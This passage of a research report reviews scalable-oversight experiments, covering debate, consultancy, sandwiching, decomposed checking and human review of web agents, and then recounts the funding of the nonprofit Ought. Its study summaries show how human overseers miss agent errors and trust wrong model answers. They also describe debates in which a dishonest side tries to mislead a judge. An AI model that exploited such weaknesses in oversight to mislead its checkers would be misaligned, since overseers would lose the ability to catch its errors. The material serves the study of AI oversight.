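A later experiment got a better result without that access. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, by Bowman, summarises this 2023 work by Julian Michael and colleagues at the same university. Experienced debaters, mostly from the university's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The judges saw only the excerpts that the debaters selected, and chose the right answer 84% of the time. Debate clearly beat *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and the debates were only 68% as long as the consultancies. The experiment took many months of intensive work,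 and Bowman doubted that many easy improvements were left.

So limited context doesn't always prevent a checker from judging correctly. The 84% is well above the 69% that Ought reached with two-layer arguments, but the tasks differ greatly. The New York judges knew that exactly one of two answers was right and followed an exchange in which each side responded to the other, while Ought's judges had to decide from fixed quotations whether a single claim was true. One person judged each whole debate in New York, so the experiment doesn't show whether several people could have shared the judging.

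Longer debates may add little to judges' accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were about as accurate after one round of debate between models as after two. On hard questions they were right 65.7% of the time with debate, 62.0% when two models argued for opposite answers separately, and 56.7% with a single consultant. Hearing both sides, even separately, therefore accounted for more than half of the gain over the single consultant.

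### Non-experts with a model's help

Sandwiching, an experiment that Wentworth liked but expected to go badly, was first tested within months of his post. The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed the experiment, which uses a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers compare the result with what experts can do.

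Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used specialised exam questions and the same kind of long stories, with a five-minute limit. They hired five people for each task, and each person answered 100 questions with a chat model's help and another 100 alone. The researchers excluded one person per task who did far better than the others when working alone.

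| Accuracy (%) | Exam questions | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The participants learned to ask the model for single facts before asking for an answer, to present each option as a separate true-or-false question, and to restart the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. They invented these small decompositions as they went, but they saw the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer would not.

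Participants may have achieved part of the gain through a simpler strategy, answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on the exam questions, people were right less often when they exchanged more than one message with the model, which would be consistent with this strategy. The strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

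Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), subjects in which few participants had such knowledge. In the first, 192 people questioned a model whose initial answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Afterwards, participants answered 71% of the questions correctly, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's initial answer. Showing them arguments for both options helped when the model was wrong, but made no significant difference overall.

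The second study comes close to a test of decomposed checking. Each of 106 freelancers judged 48 answers from GPT-4, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a ranked list of smaller questions that the model had written for checking its answer. For a Lojban translation, the list started with the exact meanings of two verbs. Freelancers with the list judged correctly 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it.

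When the model was wrong, experts confirmed that at least one question on the list was likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction, though often fewer than half of the questions were. The participants still had to recognise which question mattered and interpret what they found. Both groups also became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Each participant handled the whole list with full context, so isolation can't explain the failure.

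People also struggle to find mistakes when they can see every step of a system's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to find mistakes made by an agent that browses the web, in three studies of 12 people each. In one task, people worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and they got it wrong in ten of 12 attempts. The full record of steps was too long to read comfortably. Of the three summaries tested, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

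The researchers' final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent. The test had only twelve participants, too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. The result is still a reason for concern about process supervision, which depends on people noticing when a plausible-looking step is wrong.

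### From books to a million moves

Language models made much larger trees practical. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until it had a summary of the whole book. People could judge the summaries at each level without reading the whole book. The final summaries matched human-written ones for about 5% of books. This method is amplification in practice, and it has the weakness Ought had found in its trees. Someone who compares a summary with the summaries below it cannot notice what those left out.

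The longest chain by far is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned a single move and the new position.

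For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning. If each answer is right with probability $p$, a single wrong answer competes with it, and the winner must lead by $k$ votes, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

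If the model is wrong once in 1,000 moves, it would make about 1,000 mistakes over about a million moves without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of a run with no mistakes, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The real run had no mistakes.

The formula also shows why voting helped Ought so little. Voting improves accuracy only when each judge is more likely to choose the right answer than the wrong one. If only 40% of judges recognise that a quotation is misleading, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of the right verdict from 40% to 23%. Ought's best setting instead gave any single sceptic a veto.

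The puzzle is also unusually easy to split. The next worker needs to know only the position of the disks, much as three numbers were enough in the relay puzzle Prize Strings. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps, so the model never had to decide how to divide the problem. In preliminary tests, they let models decide how to divide multiplications of large numbers, with promising results. They left open whether there are important problems that nobody can split this way.

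### When smaller steps stop helping

The same method failed on a much shorter puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. The puzzle takes 143 moves with 11 pieces of each colour and 195 with 13. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy and had them make each move in a separate call. Splitting the task this way generally helped at first, but with o4-mini the method failed beyond 11 pieces per colour.

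Most of the mistakes were on a few hard moves. The model got these wrong more than half the time, so more votes could not fix them, and the next call could not detect that the position it received was wrong. A chain's reliability therefore depends less on its length than on the error rate of its worst step.

Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by restoring some context. When answers disagreed, the model planned eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system voted across these overlapping plans. A bad move often led to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model could detect and correct. With this change, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 pieces per colour. Newer models have since outperformed o4-mini, so the exact limits are out of date. Different models also failed on largely different moves, so mixing them might help where adding votes from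 one model does not.

Errors can also be related across steps, which complicates the simple calculation for Ought's trees because the accuracy of each step is then not enough to predict the accuracy of the whole. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) concerns a tax task with five required parts, in which an early misclassification can distort everything after it. If each part is right 90% of the time, all five are right 59% of the time when errors are independent, 90% when they all fall on the same difficult cases, and 50% when no two fall on the same case.

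Whether splitting a task helps also depends on the task's length. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares a single agent, whose context grows as it works, with a chain of agents that loses something at each handover. Its model includes a crossover depth, the number of steps beyond which the chain does better. The handover loss resembles the need to catch up in Ought's relay, but a single person working for an hour had no disadvantage comparable to the single agent's growing context.

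### Doing the work and checking it

Models have removed what was probably Ought's biggest obstacle, the cost of labour. The Towers of Hanoi run needed at least three million answers. Ought's contractors worked about 150 hours a week in total in late 2019, so at ten seconds per answer they would have needed more than a year. Relay players, who had ten minutes, also lost patience with repetitive checks, a problem that doesn't arise with models. A developer can also give every model call the same instructions.

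Someone still has to decide what each worker needs to know. Copies of a model also tend to share its blind spots, so their agreement can be as misleading as agreement among people who have read the same misleading quotation. And if a model writes the list of subquestions, checking every answer won't reveal a missing question, such as the one about hotels in the budget for driving to Rome.

Barnes and Christiano addressed this by letting their debaters dispute whether the subclaims together supported the conclusion, and make that the subject of the next round. This would have given Ought's second expert a way to attack the argument about the film banned in China. But it works only if the expert can find the gap and explain it to the judge.

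The successes with models mostly show that splitting a task can make a system more capable. In the Towers of Hanoi, a short program can verify all million moves, so nobody has to trust the models or read their work. Iterated amplification and debate also need splitting to let a person verify an answer that no program can check. A person could verify any single move in the puzzle, but checking them all at ten seconds each would take about 2,900 hours, and a random sample would almost certainly miss a single mistake.

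The human evidence on verification is much weaker. Debate helped judges who could see only excerpts, but lists of smaller questions and records of an agent's steps did little to improve accuracy. None of these human studies varied how finely a check was split while keeping the checkers isolated, so they do not settle the comparison between one-layer and two-layer arguments, which Ought's work on claim trees left undecided.

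## Who paid, what the money bought and what funders can learn (2018 to 2026)

Ought had plenty of money when it stopped its experiments with people. ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, a summary of the charity's tax filings, shows that by the end of February 2020, two months after the last human experiment finished, Ought had taken in about $5.7 million and spent about $1.8 million. The difference would have kept Ought going at the same size for about three more years, although donors may not yet have paid everything they had promised.

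### The gifts by date

Open Philanthropy was Ought's largest known donor in these years. It worked closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving to reflect its work for other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, chose Ought's project as one of ten in a $2 million round. Elon Musk paid for the round, according to the institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from people who want to improve the distant future. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave money directly and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange collapsed in November 2022.

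| Date | Donor | Amount | Ought's main work at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | One unnamed donor | $118,275 | Groundwork |
| May 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $525,000 | Groundwork |
| 2018 | Future of Life Institute | $225,000 over two years | Mosaic and the relay |
| Late 2018 | Long-Term Future Fund | $10,000 | Mosaic and the relay |
| Early 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $50,000 | Start of factored evaluation |
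| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 over two years | Claim trees |
| January 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $1,593,333 | Human experiments just ended |
| Announced in 2020 | Paul Christiano | $900,000 | Human experiments just ended |
| Announced in 2020 | Jaan Tallinn | $150,000 | Human experiments just ended |
| Announced in 2020 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $100,000 | Human experiments just ended |
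| Announced in 2020 | Smaller donors | $40,559 | Human experiments just ended |
| 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $542,000 | Elicit |
| By July 2022 | Future Fund | $5,000,000 | Elicit |
| 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $358,000 | Elicit |

The first row comes from Siviq's *Ought Inc*, which reproduces the charity's first tax return. Ought spent $62,996 of that money on contractors, while Stuhlmüller worked full-time without pay. The 2021 gift appears in Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026), which copies an entry from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's records.

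The table is incomplete. Ought's revenue up to February 2021 was about $7.5 million, and the gifts listed up to the 2020 announcement add up to about $4.7 million. The other $2.7 million or so must have come mostly from gifts of unpublished size, such as the grant Christiano made alongside Open Philanthropy's first one in 2018.

Open Philanthropy gave Ought $3.12 million in total. The last two grants made up 83% of that and came within weeks of the end of the human experiments. Open Philanthropy probably did not know the experiments were ending, since Ought had promised more of them in its October 2019 update.

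Open Philanthropy lists no grants to Ought after January 2020. Later donors knew they were supporting a different kind of work. The Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) describes Ought as a "product-driven research lab" that was building Elicit.

### The partnership that fell through

In 2020, Ought announced $3.8 million in new donations, including Open Philanthropy's last two grants. Ought said $260,000 of Open Philanthropy's share came through a partnership with Effective Giving, an organisation that works with donors, and Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX.

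This explains why two records of the January 2020 grant disagree. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* gives the amount as $1,593,333, while Good Ventures' record of the same title gives $1,333,333, which is $260,000 less.

Delo's part of the money never arrived. Karnofsky (2019) presented the plan in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* in November 2019, but later added a note that Open Philanthropy had dropped it after legal charges against Delo. Open Philanthropy had already told a few grantees that the partnership would pay for part of their grants, so Moskovitz and Tuna paid the full amount. The lower figure therefore seems to come from the original plan, and Ought probably received $1,593,333.

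Delo had also given money to Ought directly in 2019, on the advice of Longview Philanthropy. Ought thanked him without stating the amount.

### Reasons and reservations

Open Philanthropy said it made its first grant to Ought because it considered research on amplification important and neglected, trusted Christiano's judgment, and expected Stuhlmüller to notice problems and adjust his plans. It also listed "minor indications" that Ought was well run, such as its link with Noah Goodman at Stanford and a place in StartX, a Stanford programme for new companies.

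The money was meant to pay for three or four new employees. Daniel Dewey, who investigated the grant, planned to phone Stuhlmüller once a year together with another technical adviser. They would ask about hiring, research, software and testing, and whether any important plans had changed. Dewey expected to strongly favour renewal if the research looked impressive to Open Philanthropy and its advisers, and considered other measures of success less important. Open Philanthropy did not name an experiment that Ought had to finish, or a result that would count against factored cognition.

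Open Philanthropy published much less about the two larger grants. It justified the November 2019 grant in one sentence, calling Ought's research relevant to AI alignment. In January 2020, it saw the arguments for and against much as before. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. The committee decided on support for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Neither explanation mentions a result from the experiments, although Ought had by then worked on them for more than a year. The claim-tree study, with its "brittle" results, came out in the same month as the largest grant.

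The Long-Term Future Fund was more reserved and gave only $10,000 in 2018. Its managers thought Ought had an interesting approach and a strong team but had more trouble finding staff than money. They made the grant partly to show other applicants what kind of organisation they liked. They gave more in 2019 because nearly all of Ought's money came from two sources and they wanted to help it find others.

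They had good reason to worry about hiring. By December 2018, Ought had considered about 60 people for chief operating officer without hiring anyone, and it had considered about 70 to hire one research engineer. Participants were much easier to find. When Christiano advertised for them in 2019, so many people applied that Ought had to take the ad down.

The Future of Life Institute was the only funder to name the experiments' research question in its grant. According to the project summary in its *2018 AI Grant Recipients*, nobody could yet test amplification directly with advanced AI, and the project would study it with "humans as stand-ins for AI". The institute also lists quite different work funded in the same round, including $276,000 for research on AI governance.

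### Christiano's case and his several roles

In 2019, Christiano asked readers of two online forums to donate to Ought, apply for a job there or take part in its experiments. He wrote that Ought was probably the best opportunity to turn an extra dollar into more AI safety, and disclosed that he was a donor and board member.

Christiano argued that training pushes an AI system to score well on some measure, so at best the system behaves like an expert paid according to that measure. Someone therefore has to find a measure that rewards experts for revealing what they know, even when nobody can check their work directly. Human experts can stand in for AI systems in this search. Christiano wanted the experiments to work well on a large scale before AI systems were capable enough to take part. He expected to learn enough along the way to revise his scheme substantially or abandon it, at a time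 when mistakes would still do little harm.

He also thought the work would be worthwhile even if he was wrong about AI alignment. It's easier to hire someone to run a conference that attendees will rate highly than one that helps them get what they actually want. A better way to delegate the second kind of task would be useful to any organisation.

One reader asked whether economists and other scholars of institutions had already studied this, and whether Ought planned to work with academics. Christiano answered that economists mostly study cases where the employer eventually sees at least part of the outcome. He knew of no useful work on cases where nobody ever learns the right answer. He thought institutions today rely on trusted experts, on someone trustworthy who can follow an expert's explanation, or on watching how things turn out, and he knew of none that did well without at least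 one of these. He was unsure how much economists could contribute to the easier cases, and said someone would have to ask them.

Christiano invented the scheme, donated to Ought, served unpaid on its board and advised its largest funder. Together, he and Open Philanthropy gave 92% of the $3.8 million announced in 2020.

None of this was hidden, and Christiano's gifts of $900,000 of his own money are good evidence that he believed in the project. But if he was too optimistic about factored cognition, his gifts and Open Philanthropy's could both have been too large for the same reason. A funder in this position could ask a well-informed sceptic to write down the result they expect, as Rohin Shah did, unpaid, for the relay.

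### What the participants cost

Ought paid its participants $25 an hour in 2019. At 150 hours a week, their wages came to $3,750 a week, or about $195,000 a year. That is about 6% of what Open Philanthropy gave Ought in total.

The participants probably earned less than this in 2019, because Ought was still expanding the experiments during the year. Even if they had worked 150 hours every week from March to December, they would have earned about $160,000. Ought spent $1.18 million in the year to February 2020, so their pay was at most about 14% of its costs.

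Staff cost much more. ProPublica lists about $646,000 in salaries that year, or 55% of spending. Stuhlmüller earned $150,000, and four other employees earned between $106,000 and $114,000 each. The remaining $540,000 or so covered participants, contractors, taxes, offices and everything else. The summary doesn't list software separately, but employees and contractors wrote Ought's programs, so most of the cost of Mosaic and its successors is probably in these two amounts.

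Software became a much larger expense with Elicit. Intellispect, another summary of the filings, lists $1.13 million for information technology in the year to February 2023, 36% of that year's spending. Most of this probably went to computing and access to language models. The amount is nearly six times the yearly cost of 150 hours a week of human work, although it also paid for a service with thousands of users. An answer from a model costs far less than one from a person, but the total cost depends on how many answers the system needs.

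We can also use these numbers to consider whether wages forced Ought to stop. If each judgment took ten minutes, the task length in the factored cognition hypothesis, the 2,722 judgments in the claim-tree study would have cost about $11,000. Deeper trees would have been more expensive. A five-layer tree with 150 steps and 7.5 judgments per step would have cost about $4,700 in judges' wages, and 50 such trees would have cost about $235,000. Ought had $3.8 million left in February 2020.

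However, judging 50 five-layer trees would have taken 150 hours a week for more than a year, and someone would also have had to write the trees. A two-layer argument in the study had about four steps, so each five-layer argument would have been more than 35 times as long. Two more layers would have raised the judges' wages for 50 trees to about $2.4 million. The cost of human work ruled out very deep trees, but it did not prevent Ought from going somewhat deeper or repeating the study with better methods. The supply of skilled staff time probably limited Ought more than this cost did.

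### Other human experiments at the time

Ought may have been an exception in a field that otherwise experimented on machines. Irving and Askell partly supported this view in their 2019 call for social scientists, where they wrote that most AI safety researchers focused on machine learning and lacked the background to run careful experiments on people.

But *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also names Ought as one of several earlier projects of its kind. Others had studied how an AI system could learn what people want when those people plan badly or put too much weight on the near future, and had compared ways of collecting demonstrations from people who make mistakes.

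Irving and Askell had also tried informal debates. In one game, two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge could not see the photograph, and each debater could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest player usually won. But a judge could spoil the game by asking both players to name as many details as they could in 15 seconds, because people find it hard to invent details that quickly. An AI system might not find it hard, so Irving and Askell did not want to run a full experiment without help from people who knew how to design one.

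Their debates about theoretical computer science went worse at first. After a whole debate, a layperson sided with the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, and the honest expert had not noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

When OpenAI published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, it announced that it was starting such research itself and hiring social scientists to do it. The physics debates followed later in 2019. So at least two organisations in San Francisco were testing human judges that year, and researchers in New York soon did the same.

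Ought made an unusually large commitment to human experiments, which were its main work for about a year and a half. By late 2019, more than 60 people were taking part. No large profession developed around this work. Someone who later advised social scientists about careers in AI safety guessed that the kind of job the paper described had perhaps zero to two openings a year.

Irving and Askell also listed what a good task for such an experiment needs, and Ought's film-review task met only some of the conditions. The experts knew more than the judges, and the judges could rely on quotations. But the experimenters must know the right answer, and Ought came to doubt some of its labels. The experiment also needs enough questions, judges and debaters for a statistically significant result, and 49 trees were too few to compare one layer with two. Irving and Askell suggested that money could help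 to find expert debaters, since "ML is a well funded field". Ought had the money by early 2020 but was no longer running the experiments.

### What general support allowed

All three of Open Philanthropy's grants were for general support, so Ought could spend them as it thought best. This was probably the right choice in 2018. Nobody knew what a good experiment on factored cognition looked like, and Ought went through four different designs (Mosaic, the relay, the Pitchfork game and the claim trees) in little more than a year. A grant that paid only for SAT questions in Mosaic would have tied Ought to a task it soon had good reason to drop.

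General support also let Ought move to Elicit without asking anyone to renew their support for the original question. This was not a misuse of the money, since Open Philanthropy had noted in 2018 that Ought expected to focus more on applications over time, and had listed its flexibility as a reason for the grant. In its 2020 announcement, Ought called itself an "unusual research-product hybrid organization" and described its donors' approach as "hits-based", meaning they accept that many grants achieve little as long as a few achieve a great deal.

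By that standard, the grants may have done well, since they helped create a company that investors valued at $100 million in 2025. According to Siviq, Ought reported net assets of $10.1 million in February 2025, after spending only $43,510 over the year. Ought received shares in Elicit when Elicit became a separate company, so much of this may be shares that it cannot easily spend. If some of it is cash, Ought could pay for more experiments with human participants itself.

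A funder who wanted to know whether splitting up an evaluation makes it more accurate did not find out. Under hits-based giving, it is acceptable for a project to fail, but the next funder learns little if nobody can tell whether the idea failed or the test was too small. Ought's experiments were in that position in January 2020. Ought had published the data and a list of improvements, but no funder had set aside money to make them. Even the Future of Life Institute, which had funded research on the question in 2018, gave its 2023 support to the organisation rather than to that research.

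The researchers' own interests and the rapid progress of language models might have ended Ought's experiments under any kind of grant, not just general support. OpenAI paid for its own debate experiments, and its team also concluded in 2020 that theory or experiments with machine learning would probably be more useful than further work with people. The suggestions below are inferences from a single case, and nobody can observe how Ought would have behaved with different funding.

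### Paying for an answer

A funder could give general support while researchers look for a workable experiment, then offer a separate project grant for a larger test. The second grant could go to the same organisation or another one, and its size would depend on how large a difference the funder wants to detect.

Suppose one-layer arguments give the right verdict with probability $p_1$ and two-layer arguments with probability $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, an experiment needs roughly

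$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

claims at each depth. The table assumes as many judgments per claim as in Ought's study, ten minutes per judgment and $25 an hour.

| Accuracy with one layer | Accuracy with two layers | Claims needed at each depth | Judges' wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 69% | 2,170 | $350,000 |
| 65% | 75% | 326 | $53,000 |
| 65% | 80% | 135 | $22,000 |

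The first row is the difference Ought observed. Using the same claims at both depths, as Ought did, could reduce the numbers somewhat. Preparing the arguments would add a lot to the cost, since two people had to read each review and one had to write the argument.

A funder could therefore have found out fairly cheaply whether a second layer helps a great deal, but detecting a small benefit would have cost much more. Iterated amplification needs only a small gain from each round, so if a project grant had paid for the cheaper test and the result was "no large effect", both supporters and critics could have accepted it without changing their minds.

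Project grants also make it harder to keep good staff between projects, and hiring was already Ought's main difficulty. They can keep people working on a task after they have learned that it is the wrong one. A review halfway through, when the researchers can propose a new design and the funder can refuse it, would reduce this problem but take more of the funder's time.

Preregistration would have dealt with the search through thousands of settings in the claim-tree study. A funder could ask for it only at the second stage, because researchers who are still changing their software and instructions every week have little to commit to. A simpler option for small studies is to choose the settings on half of the trees and report the accuracy on the other half, although with 49 trees each half would have been very small. Neither method helps if the task is badly chosen or the labels are doubtful.

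*Academic partners* could have brought experience with experiments and a reason to publish results that others could build on. Researchers at New York University, for example, published two negative results on debate before a third experiment favoured it. Ought posted its results on its own website, which was quick and let it share every judgment. But nobody had to review the posts first, and no other group seems to have repeated the experiments.

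University researchers may also prefer to study a new question rather than repeat someone else's experiment on film reviews. Ought's earlier collaboration with Oxford, ThinkAgain, had produced little of use to Ought. A university researcher may not be independent, either. Owain Evans of Oxford led the Future of Life Institute project, but he also sat on Ought's board, and Ought paid him about $31,000 in the year to February 2020. Ought's review board was made up of outsiders, but they gave advice and did not run experiments.

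The cheapest useful step might have been to pay an independent group to repeat the claim-tree study with new reviews and a fixed rule for combining judgments. The judges would have cost about $11,000, and preparing the arguments and running the study would have cost several times that. The total would still have been a small fraction of the January 2020 grant. The repeat study could have shown whether the 69% result was due to chance before anyone paid for deeper trees.
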